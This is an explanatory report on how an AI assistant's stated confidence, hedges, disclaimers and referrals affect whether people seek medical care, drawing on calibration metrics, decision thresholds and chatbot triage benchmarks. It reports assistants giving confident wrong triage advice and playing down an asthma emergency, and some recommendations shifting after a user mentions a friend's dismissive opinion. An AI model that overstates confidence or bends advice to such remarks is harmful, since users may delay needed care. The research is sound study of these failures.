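# How an AI assistant's expressed confidence affects whether people seek professional help

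## What does it mean for an assistant to sound confident, and how could that affect seeking help?

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more. People ask them about problems such as a lump, poor sleep or a letter from a landlord's lawyer, often before deciding whether to see a professional. According to the KFF poll figures in Hua, Na and Ayubcha's *CARE-BENCH* (2026), about 13% of US adults had asked an AI assistant a health question in the past year with that decision as a major reason. The answer can sound more or less sure, and readers might treat how sure it sounds as a reason to seek professional help or not to. Finding out whether they do is difficult, partly because researchers use "confidence", "trust" and "reliance" to mean several different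 things.

### One headache, four answers

Suppose someone tells an AI assistant that they have had a headache for three days and that painkillers help for a while, then asks whether they should see anyone about it. Here are four invented answers.

- Flat reassurance: "This is a tension headache. Rest, drink water, and it will pass."
- A hedge: "This is probably a tension headache, but I'm not sure; it could be a migraine. Rest and drink water."
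- A disclaimer: "This is a tension headache. Rest, drink water, and it will pass. AI can make mistakes. This is not medical advice."
- A referral with a time limit: "This is a tension headache. Rest and drink water. If you still have it on Friday, see your GP. If it suddenly becomes very severe, or one side of your body goes weak, phone 999."

The flat reassurance would do most people no harm. *Headaches*, a page from Scotland's public health information service, NHS inform, says that most headaches are not serious and can often be treated at home. It then lists the signs that call for an ambulance or the emergency department, including a headache that starts suddenly and is very severe, and weakness down one side of the body. The assistant's wording matters for the minority who have, or later develop, one of those signs.

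The hedge expresses doubt about the diagnosis. The reader learns that a second condition is possible, but not what to do if that condition is the right one.

The disclaimer contains no information about this headache. The same two sentences could appear under an answer about chest pain or a recipe, so they cannot help anyone tell a safe answer from a dangerous one.

An assistant can also express doubt about its own judgment, but none of the four answers does so in a form specific to this case, such as "I can't examine you, and you haven't told me whether you hit your head." In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) distinguish direct uncertainty, which is about a fact, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the knowledge behind a claim. In their example of a criminal trial, uncertainty about whether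 the accused is guilty is direct, and uncertainty about a witness's credibility is indirect. An everyday phrase like "I'm not sure" can mean either that the symptoms fit two conditions or that the assistant is a poor judge of symptoms. The first reading may make someone start to worry about migraine, while the second may just lead them to try another website.

The referral states the diagnosis as flatly as the reassurance does, but also explains when to act. Advice can therefore change while expressed doubt stays the same. Advice can also be firm when the diagnosis is unknown. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* gives the example of someone with severe chest pain and breathlessness, who should go to emergency care even though nobody yet knows the cause.

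Real answers mix all of these elements. Hua and colleagues reprint ChatGPT-5.5's answer, from May 2026, to a user who wrote only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The answer began with self-care, listed many circumstances in which to call 911, went through common causes, and ended with questions about the symptoms. Their benchmark sorts answers into four actions (ask for more information, self-care or monitoring, non-urgent care, urgent care), and they judge that asking, which came last, was the right step at that point. An experiment that compares a "cautious" answer with a "confident" one may have changed several of these elements at once. Unless the researchers publish the wording, nobody can tell which element produced any effect.

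### Confidence, fluency and calibration

Expressed confidence is how sure an assistant sounds or says it is, regardless of how likely it is to be right. It can be expressed in numbers ("I'm 80% sure") or in words. A hedge is a phrase that signals doubt about a claim. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) uses a puzzle in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. Asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, a model can write that it *might* be, write "I don't know", or give a low score on a scale from 1 to 5.

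An assistant can also express confidence by leaving out any mention of doubt. Van der Bles and colleagues' nine-step scale for expressing uncertainty starts with a full probability distribution and passes through phrases like "very likely". The eighth step is not mentioning uncertainty, and the ninth is explicitly denying that there is any. A flat reassurance is at the eighth step, even without a word like "definitely".

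Behind the wording there is a second quantity, and in front of it a third. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, separate them:

- Internal confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or from how often it gives the same answer when someone asks repeatedly.
- Verbalised confidence is what the model writes.
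- Perceived confidence is what a reader takes the writing to mean.

The confidence a model states can differ from both its actual confidence and the confidence a reader perceives. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may reflect a communication style learned in training more than the model's actual confidence. On the reader's side, Terranova and colleagues argue that a word like "probably" covers a fuzzy range, so they asked their annotators for a lower and an upper bound instead of a single figure. Perceived confidence matters most for a decision about care because it is the only one of the three available to the person deciding.

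Calibration is how closely an assistant's expressed confidence matches its accuracy. If an assistant makes a hundred claims with 80% confidence, about eighty should be right; if only sixty are, it is overconfident by twenty points. Calibration can't be judged from a single answer. An assistant that is right about 70% of headaches and says it is "70% sure" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers to doubt. For that, its confidence has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, a property researchers call discrimination.

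Fluency is how smooth, complete and well organised an answer seems, whether or not it is correct. Psychologists also use the term "processing fluency" for how easy something feels to take in, which readers often treat as a sign that it is true, as *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) explains. Fluency and confidence often occur together, but a writer can vary them separately. For example, "I can't tell which of these two conditions you have, and here is how they differ" is fluent but expresses uncertainty. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats expressed confidence as a cue to credibility in addition to fluency. In a study of diabetes self-management, *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026) uses "fluency illusion" to mean a sequence in which good language suggests authority and apparent authority leads people to act uncritically. The step from apparent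 authority to action is the stronger claim and needs separate evidence.

### Trust, reliance and the level of care

Trust is a person's attitude towards the assistant, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with an answer, such as adopting it or checking it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may think little of a system and still have to depend on it. A parent asking a chatbot about a feverish child at three in the morning may be in this position. Overreliance means following an answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also treats overreliance as an action rather than a feeling.

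Scoring people's reliance on an assistant requires knowing which of its answers were right, and users seldom know that. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, note that people looking for health information often lack the medical knowledge to verify an answer, so their real decision may be whether to ask an assistant at all.

Care-seeking means contacting a doctor, therapist, emergency service or other health professional. This is narrower than "help-seeking" as psychologists often use it. *Emotional connectedness and adolescent help-seeking behavior for mental health problems* adopts Rickwood and Thomas's definition, which covers any attempt to get outside help with a mental health concern, including from informal and self-help sources. Telling a chatbot about one's distress arguably counts, so a study could report that assistants increase help-seeking even if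 no participant contacted a health professional.

Self-triage is a layperson's decision about whether, where and how soon to get care. Under-triage is choosing or advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage is choosing or advising more. According to *The Triage Capability of Laypersons* (Kopka, Feufel and colleagues, 2022), under-triage puts the patient's health at risk, and over-triage can fill emergency departments with people who did not need to be there.

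Both overreliance and underreliance on an assistant can lead to under-triage. Suppose someone has a headache that needs a GP this week. They may stay at home because they followed the assistant's wrong advice to do so, which is overreliance, or because they ignored its correct advice to see the GP, which is underreliance. So we cannot tell from a count of missed appointments whether people rely on assistants too much or too little. Greater reliance can lead to more care or less, depending on what the assistant advised.

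### From wording to a visit

The wording of an answer normally affects whether someone gets care through a sequence of steps. The reader notices the wording, revises their belief about the problem, decides to see someone, and then does so, provided care is affordable and available. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) describes a similar sequence for safety warnings, from attention through comprehension, beliefs and attitudes, and motivation to compliance. The process can stop at any stage.

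An assistant can express uncertainty without affecting whether people seek help, because they may not take it in. Someone who has seen the same disclaimer under two hundred answers may stop noticing it, and someone who does notice a hedge may still read "probably" as "yes".

Even if a reader notices a cue about the assistant's confidence, it may change the wrong belief. A disclaimer that works as worded lowers the reader's opinion of the assistant but gives them no new reason to think their headache is serious, so they may fall back on whatever they believed before they asked. Doubt about the diagnosis is more directly relevant to the headache, but the reader can still settle on the milder of the two possibilities.

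Worry does not automatically lead to a plan either. Zhou and colleagues draw on older theories of health communication that separate perceiving a threat from believing one can do something effective about it. A hedge can at best make someone perceive a threat, while a referral gives them something to do. A referral may also provide what *Facilitators of professional psychological help-seeking among university students* calls a triggering event, a change that turns a vague intention into a concrete decision; "if you still have it on Friday" at least specifies a day. A referral might even work without changing what people believe about their headache, since some will go because the assistant told them to.

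The last step, getting care, has little to do with language. *Patient-centred access to health care* (Levesque, Harris and Russell, 2013) defines affordability as people's economic capacity to spend money and time on appropriate services, including lost earnings, and availability as whether they can physically reach services in a timely manner. Even with a good referral, a casual worker who cannot take Friday morning off faces both problems.

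Cancer researchers divide the time between noticing a bodily change and first consulting a professional into intervals. *The Andersen Model of Total Patient Delay*, a systematic review, proposed an appraisal interval, which lasts until the person sees a reason to discuss the change with a professional, and a help-seeking interval, which runs from then until the first consultation. Allard, Bouchard and colleagues (2026), in *I never thought to bring them up to the doctor*, place online searching in the appraisal interval, and asking an assistant presumably belongs there too. In the model they use, a lack of insurance, urgent work or having no regular doctor may prolong the help-seeking interval or return a person to appraising the symptom alone. That person may well then ask the assistant again.

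The effect of a hedge can shrink quickly between reading an answer and seeing a GP. Suppose 1,000 people read the hedged answer. If half notice the hedge, half of those take the headache more seriously, half of those decide to see a GP, and half of those go, there will be about 60 visits, some of which would have happened anyway. A study that measured only whether people took the headache more seriously would count 250 people.

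### How far each outcome lies from care

Studies in this area measure outcomes at different steps leading up to seeking care. The table ranks these outcomes, starting with the one farthest from actually seeking care.

| Outcome | In the headache case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | The person scores the assistant on a scale | Whether they follow its answer |
| Agreement with the answer | They also say "tension headache" | Whether they thought so already, and what they will do |
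| Checking other sources | They look up headaches elsewhere | Whether the search ends with a professional |
| Stated intention | They rate how likely they are to see a GP | Whether they go |
| Choice of care in a vignette (a short written case) | They pick a level of care for the symptoms described | Whether they would pick it when ill, busy and paying |
| Reported behaviour | They say in a survey that they saw a GP, or put it off | Whether they remember correctly, and whether the answer was the reason |
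| Recorded behaviour | A clinic's records show the visit | Whether the answer prompted it, and whether they needed it |

Raees and Papangelis observe that agreement does not show how the advice influenced anyone, because a person who would have said "tension headache" anyway also counts as agreeing. Asking people for their judgement both before and after they see the answer partly addresses this problem.

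Whether stated intention or vignette choice should rank higher is debatable. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, gave people a case based on a real patient and asked whether they would go to emergency care, see or call a doctor, or treat it themselves if they or someone close to them had the symptoms. This forces a choice between real alternatives, and where researchers have determined which one is correct, they can count under-triage and over-triage, which a "how likely are you" scale does not allow. But people reading a vignette are not deciding about symptoms they have, so an intention about one's own symptom, stated on the day one has it, could reasonably rank higher.

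A study's label for its outcome doesn't reliably show where that outcome belongs in the table. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), on decision support in industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance", meaning what people expect to do, and states that it did not record whether they accepted particular recommendations. Other studies are less careful about this distinction. Mental health research separates attitudes, intentions and behaviours, and reserves "behaviour" for concrete acts such as booking an appointment, as *Australian men's help-seeking intentions for anxiety symptoms* explains. Even in that field, few instruments measure behaviour. The scoping review *Mental health literacy measures evaluating knowledge, attitudes and help-seeking* counted 20 measures of attitudes to help-seeking or treatment, 11 of intentions and four of actual behaviour, and nobody had validated any of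 the four.

Studies can be judged by how closely what they measure relates to seeking care, and also by whether they can show cause. An experiment that randomly assigns wordings can show that hedged wording reduced trust without measuring whether people went to a doctor. A survey of people who delayed seeing a doctor covers the relevant outcome, but it usually cannot show that the assistant's tone contributed to the delay.

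## When should an assistant's doubt send someone to a professional?

An experiment might find that hedged answers make more people see a doctor. Some of those visits would catch something serious, and others would only use up the patient's morning and a GP's time. To judge whether the increase is good, we need a rule for who ought to go. Medical decision theory has one that is simple enough to work out by hand.

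### The threshold

Suppose a visit costs V, counting money, time and hassle, and missing needed care costs H in the same units. Someone whose chance of needing care is p pays V for certain if they go. If they stay at home they pay H with probability p, which averages out at p × H. Going is cheaper when V is less than p × H, which means when

p > V/H

Suppose V = 100 and H = 5,000, which makes the threshold 100/5,000, or 2%. (These numbers are invented, as are all the costs and headcounts based on them below.) If a well-calibrated assistant writes "I'm 95% sure it's nothing," there is still a 5% chance of something, though most people would feel reassured. If that something needs care, staying at home costs 5% × 5,000 = 250 on average, against 100 for a visit, so the person should go. Staying at home makes sense only if the assistant is more than 98% sure.

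Small errors in calibration matter a lot this close to certainty. An assistant that is right 96% of the time when it writes "99% sure" is overconfident by only three percentage points. But the 1% risk it implies is below the 2% threshold, while the true risk of 4% is twice the threshold.

Pauker and Kassirer devised the rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient with an uncertain diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the original formula, which is to treat when the probability of disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + benefit ÷ harm). The benefit is what a patient with the disease gains from treatment, and the harm is what a patient without it loses. In the example, someone who needs care gains 5,000 − 100 = 4,900 by going, and someone who doesn't loses 100. The threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 49), which is 2% again. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided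 by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the idea to decisions other than treatment, including referral to a higher level of care. A layperson deciding whether to see anyone faces the same trade-off, but with a much vaguer idea of the probability.

Doctors can also look for more information before they decide, so Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) has two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and in between tests first and uses the result to decide. The easiest test for an assistant is to ask a question. If the answer to "Did it come on suddenly?" could move someone's estimated risk from 1% to 30%, the assistant should ask before it reassures or refers them. In CARE-BENCH, however, Hua and colleagues found that models given a short safety instruction asked only about a third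 of the time when asking was the right step.

Doctors work with thresholds close to 2%, though that figure may look absurdly cautious. Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a threshold of 2.0% for formally testing emergency patients for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* gives 1.8% for a suspected blood clot in the lung. Both figures are for testing people who have already reached a hospital, so their match with the invented example is a coincidence.

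A threshold from general practice is closer to the decision to seek care. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS in England, used a 3% risk that the symptoms mean cancer as its threshold for urgent referral, and a lower one for children. Under the simple rule, a 3% threshold means treating a missed cancer as about 33 times as bad as a referral.

Any risk threshold above zero will miss some cases. Of the 1,670 patients whose risk Kline and colleagues' method put below 2%, 28 had acute coronary syndrome within 30 days.

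### A thousand users

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about a symptom, and 50 of them need care. Assume for now that everyone follows the advice, that only the assistant's doubt sends people to a doctor, and that a visit prevents all the harm.

| Policy | Cost of visits | Cost of missed care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everyone | 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Reassure everyone | 0 | 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 | 250,000 |
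| Express doubt on 200 cases, including 45 of the 50 | 200 × 100 = 20,000 | 5 × 5,000 = 25,000 | 45,000 |
| Express doubt on 200 cases at random, including about 10 of the 50 | 200 × 100 = 20,000 | 40 × 5,000 = 200,000 | 220,000 |
| Doubt on the same 200 cases as in the third row, but only half of those people go | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 27.5 × 5,000 = 137,500 | 147,500 |

The assistant expresses doubt equally often in the third and fourth rows, so a researcher who counted hedges would score them the same, but their totals differ by 175,000. Well-aimed doubt puts people on the correct side of the threshold. Of the 200 doubtful cases, 45 need care (22.5%), compared with 5 of the 800 reassured ones (about 0.6%). When the doubt is random, the risk is 5% in both groups, and the 800 people the assistant reassured should also have seen a professional.

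Random doubt still costs 30,000 less than reassuring everyone, but only because the average user's risk, 5%, is above the threshold. A visit by a randomly chosen user is therefore worth making on average.

The last row assumes that people who need care are no more likely to heed the doubt than people who don't. On average, 22.5 of the 45 then see a professional, and the other 22.5 go without care, as do the five the assistant missed. The total more than triples, although the assistant's judgement is unchanged. For well-aimed doubt to beat a policy of sending everyone, assuming everyone obeys that policy, about 73% of the people it warns would have to go.

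### Sure of the diagnosis, unsure about waiting

The p in the rule is the chance of needing care. Assistants more often express confidence in a diagnosis, which can be the same for two people whose chances of needing care differ. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that each of two people has a tension headache. For one of them, nearly all of the remaining 5% is migraine that can safely wait, and the chance of a bleed around the brain is 0.1%. For the other, the chance of a bleed is 3%. The first can stay at home and the second should see a doctor, yet "I'm 95% sure it's a tension headache" is equally accurate for both. Doubt about the diagnosis can also be harmless. Someone who is equally likely to have either of two kinds of cold has no reason to see a doctor.

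Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that the confidence that matters in triage is confidence that dangerous alternatives have been ruled out. In their illustrative case, a 41-year-old woman tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds, that it was the worst of her life, or that it began as she lifted a suitcase, and the tool doesn't ask. Although the tool reads what she typed correctly, it suggests tension headache and migraine, mentions a bleed around the brain only when prompted, and assigns her to routine follow-up.

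A plausible diagnosis can also hide the danger when the patient suggests it. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT the message "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning." An ordinary stomach upset is a sensible first guess, but if the person has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, the cause may be diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. ChatGPT did ask about major medical conditions, but only near the end of a long answer, after advice on fluids and bland food, so a sick person who stopped reading at the food advice would have missed the question.

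### Would it be safer to send everyone?

If H is so much larger than V, an assistant could recommend a professional every time. In the invented example, doing so costs less than half as much as reassuring everyone.

It also produces 950 unnecessary visits. In CARE-BENCH, Hua and colleagues cite research linking crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes, so a needless visit can harm other patients. V omits this harm if it counts only the visitor's own time and money. Sivanathan and colleagues add that one unneeded referral can lead to a series of further tests.

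The case for sending everyone also depends on how many users need care. If only 10 of the 1,000 do, sending everyone still costs 100,000, while reassuring everyone costs 50,000. The share of users who need care could easily be that low for an assistant that answers questions about minor aches.

People may also learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong. The best-known evidence concerns tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where recent local warnings had more often been false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter note that earlier research had found little evidence of such an effect, and casualty figures cannot show whether residents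 had stopped listening. The study also doesn't test whether people tire of "see your doctor" in the same way. If they did, and only half followed the advice, sending everyone would cost 175,000 in the example instead of 100,000.

The usual reply is that the harms are unequal, since one missed case in the example does as much harm as 50 visits. Trauma services accept a similar imbalance. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports that the American College of Surgeons' trauma committee wants under-triage of at most 5% and suggests that over-triage of up to 35% may be acceptable.

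Many patients seem to want testing even when their risk of cancer is low. Banks, Hollinghurst and colleagues (2014) gave 3,469 people at English general practices vignettes in which symptoms carried a 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% risk of cancer. In their first vignette, 88% of participants chose testing, and participants clearly preferred it even at a 1% risk. These choices were hypothetical, and participants did not have to undergo procedures such as a colonoscopy.

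Unequal harms justify setting a low threshold, but not ignoring it. Under the well-aimed policy, sending the 800 reassured people as well would add 80,000 to the total and remove 25,000. This would be worthwhile only if H, the harm of missing needed care, were greater than 16,000. Someone who puts H at 20,000 should therefore prefer to send everyone, for a total of 100,000 rather than 120,000. So the argument over constant caution is partly about the size of H and partly about how well the assistant can tell cases apart. If it can't tell them apart at all, and the average user's risk is above the threshold, sending everyone is the best it can do, but the case for doing so weakens as the assistant gets better at sorting.

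Somebody also has to choose how to weigh unnecessary referrals against missed emergencies, and at present that choice is mostly hidden. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient in a vignette needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. From the two answers, they inferred how many unnecessary referrals each model in effect treated as equal to one missed emergency. A ratio of 10 to 1, for instance, means referring anyone whose risk is above 1 in 11. When the researchers specified no ratio, the implied one varied substantially between models and with how much reasoning a model did, so two assistants could agree about someone's risk and still give opposite advice.

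Yamin and colleagues don't think there is one correct ratio, because an anxious parent at midnight and the staff of a crowded emergency department may reasonably want different ones. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* takes a similar view of GP referrals, arguing that science can't settle how many are acceptable for each missed case and that people outside medicine should have a say.

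### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule allows only for going or never going, but people can also wait and see. Someone with a 1% risk today might stay at home until Friday and go if the headache is still there. Waiting gives them more information but delays care, which matters little for a strained muscle and enormously for a bleed around the brain. A referral with a time limit can therefore be better advice than either "go now" or "stay at home".

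The sum should also include anxiety. If each warning causes worry worth 20, the cost of the well-aimed policy rises from 45,000 to 49,000, which doesn't change the ranking. But a visit that ends in good news relieves worry, which makes V smaller.

Some visits also fail to prevent the harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues' version of the formula allows for treatment that works only partly and for people who weigh its burdens differently. If a visit prevents half of H, the threshold in the example doubles to 4%. For someone who also minds the visit twice as much, it is 8%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that people often depart from expected-cost reasoning, which may be one reason doctors have made little use of the model.

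The rule's most awkward omission is unequal access. Suppose a casual worker loses a day's pay by seeing a GP, so V is 400 and the threshold is 8%. Under the rule, a salaried colleague with the same headache and the same 5% risk should see a GP, but the worker should stay at home. Real choices show some of this pattern. Banks and colleagues found that people with higher household incomes were more likely to choose testing for two of the three cancers studied, as were people with shorter journeys to the test centre. The arithmetic may be right for the worker as things stand, but an assistant that followed it would give poorer people less cautious advice about the same symptoms. It could instead use one threshold for everyone and look for an easier way for the worker to get help. If the time and trouble of calling a free nurse phone line put V at only 20, and the call would catch the problem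 as reliably as a GP, the threshold for calling is 0.4%.

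## Do assistants sound less sure when they are wrong, and can training change that?

An assistant's doubt helps people decide whether to seek care only if the assistant expresses it when its answers are likely to be wrong. To test whether assistants do this, researchers give models written cases and compare their answers with clinicians' judgements or an exam key. These tests measure only what a model writes, because they involve no patients deciding whether to see a doctor.

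### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers ask a model to state its confidence with each answer and sort the answers into bins by confidence. Within each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of those answers that were right, and confₘ is their average confidence. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width. Three are enough for an example in which an invented assistant answers 100 questions about whether a symptom can wait.

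| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points | 9.0 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 55% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| All | 100 | 75 | 75% | | **11.0** |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 11 points, or 0.11. The assistant's average confidence, 85%, exceeds its accuracy, 75%, by only 10 points. ECE is larger because it measures the size of each gap regardless of direction, so the slight underconfidence in the 55% row doesn't offset the overconfidence in the other two.

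A low ECE doesn't guarantee discrimination, because writing "75% sure" under all 100 answers would bring the ECE down to zero without separating right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination can be measured as how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. An assistant that always writes "75% sure" scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. The assistant in the table scores 59%, which is not much better.

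An assistant can also be badly calibrated but discriminate perfectly. Suppose it states 60% whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong. With the same 75 right answers, its ECE is 42.5 points, but anyone who noticed the pattern could catch every mistake. A developer could fix this assistant by relabelling 60% as 100% and 50% as 0%, but relabelling would not help the one that always states 75%, because it gives right and wrong answers the same number.

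Tahermazandarani and colleagues also measure the share of all answers that are confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a stated confidence above 80%. In the table, 12 of 100 answers are confident errors. These are the dangerous errors for someone deciding whether to stay at home.

### High confidence on almost everything

The clearest evidence about advice on care comes from psychiatry. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) gave each chatbot 112 cases and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate emergency assessment, and rate its confidence. Of the 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% were "high", but the chatbots chose the reference urgency level only about 53% of the time.

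So the ratings can't have been much use for telling right answers from wrong ones. Only about 73 ratings were below "high". Even if all of them were for wrong answers, the chatbots would still have rated roughly 700 of their 786 wrong answers "high". In 23 of 415 answers to emergency cases (5.5%), the chatbot wrongly recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately, and it was highly confident all 23 times.

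In 763 of the 786 wrong answers, though, the chatbot recommended more urgent care than the reference level. The advice was cautious but expressed with certainty. A user who trusted it would seldom have missed an emergency, but might well have gone to hospital for something that could wait a week.

Some of the confidence may have been reasonable, because the messages were long (typically about 560 words) and contained every fact needed to choose a level. But two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. "High" confidence in a single level is hard to justify for the 48 cases, out of 112, in which the clinicians' ratings were split between neighbouring levels.

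Exam questions have agreed answers, and researchers can ask a model to give its confidence as a number. Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence | ECE | Confident errors (share of all answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.040 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.119 | 18.0% |
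| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 0.193 | 24.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 0.171 | 22.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.489 | 49.8% |

Mistral-7B, a small model, was confident in practically every answer it got wrong. GPT-5, the newest of the five models, stated confidence close to its accuracy. Only about a fifth of its wrong answers came with confidence above 80%, which suggests that it sounded less sure when it was wrong. Good calibration on medical questions is therefore possible, at least when someone asks for a number and the question has a listed answer.

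GPT-5's calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2% of the time. Its average confidence fell to 69%, but its accuracy fell much further, so its ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.600. GPT-4o, which was worse calibrated on the normal questions, chose the new option about twice as often (38.2%).

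The description of the patient was still complete, and only the list of answers was faulty. This makes the test slightly odd and harsher than it looks, because a model that worked out the correct answer had no option for indicating that it was missing. The closest everyday equivalent may be someone who asks whether they have food poisoning or a stomach bug when they have neither.

In a separate test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to the questions, for instance that some clinical details might be incomplete, without removing any information. Confidence hardly changed (GPT-4o's fell from 90.9% to 89.5% under the strongest warning), and they count this as a failure. But accuracy also stayed about the same, so good calibration did not require lower confidence.

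Assistants may serve people less well in languages other than English. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on medical exam questions in Arabic and in English translation. Llama 3.3 70B got 58% right in English and 42% in Arabic. The models' stated confidence had only a limited correlation with whether their answers were right, so an Arabic speaker could get worse answers with no reliable sign of it.

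### The ChatGPT Health dispute

The most widely reported figure on missed emergencies concerns ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 vignettes and ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. In 33 of 64 answers about clear-cut emergencies (51.6%), the service recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 answers about problems that people could safely monitor at home.

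The 64 emergency answers came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In tests of four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), the service got all 128 answers right. The 51.6% failure rate therefore applies to two conditions whose danger lies in how they are developing, not to emergencies in general.

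The asthma answers show how an assistant can sound reassuring while it describes a danger. In one, ChatGPT Health correctly identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then played it down because the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. Similarly, in examples from the paper's supplement, it says the attack "doesn't appear immediately life-threatening" because the patient can still speak in full sentences. Someone struggling to breathe could easily take that to mean they can wait to get help.

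The prompt also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100%. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer asked whether the score was related to the triage errors, but neither the article nor the supplementary tables report whether it was.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether other people's opinions affected the advice. Some versions included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious"; others included a false alarm. Where two neighbouring levels of care were both acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 answers with a remark and 8 of 240 without one. Of these 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the acceptable range. In clear-cut cases, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), a difference that could easily be chance. So relatives who play down symptoms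 may change the advice in a borderline case, but this experiment gives no evidence that they can make the assistant miss a clear emergency.

The main objection is that the prompt required a single letter from A to D and told the service to choose one even if it would normally ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) used their own asthma case to test five other models, running each 25 times with the forced choice and 25 times with a free-text answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 forced choices and in all 25 free-text answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the forced choices and in all 25 free-text answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

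These results don't fully explain the original finding. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in their region. When they used the exact prompts from the original study, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of the asthma case despite the forced choice, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7. Removing the restrictions from those prompts improved some results and worsened others. Across all 17 of their scenarios, accuracy rose only from 63.6% to 70.1% when the models received patient-style messages and could answer freely. ChatGPT Health had also written its reassurances about asthma in plain sentences, as well as choosing a letter.

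Free-text answers are also hard to score. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models to pick out the main recommendation in each answer, but a frightened person skimming the same answer may pick out something else.

In later tests of newer models, error rates also differ between cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers breathing problems. Among 50 answers to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models chose the right triage level 89% of the time. But half of the cases needed immediate emergency care, so a model that always recommended it would have scored 50%.

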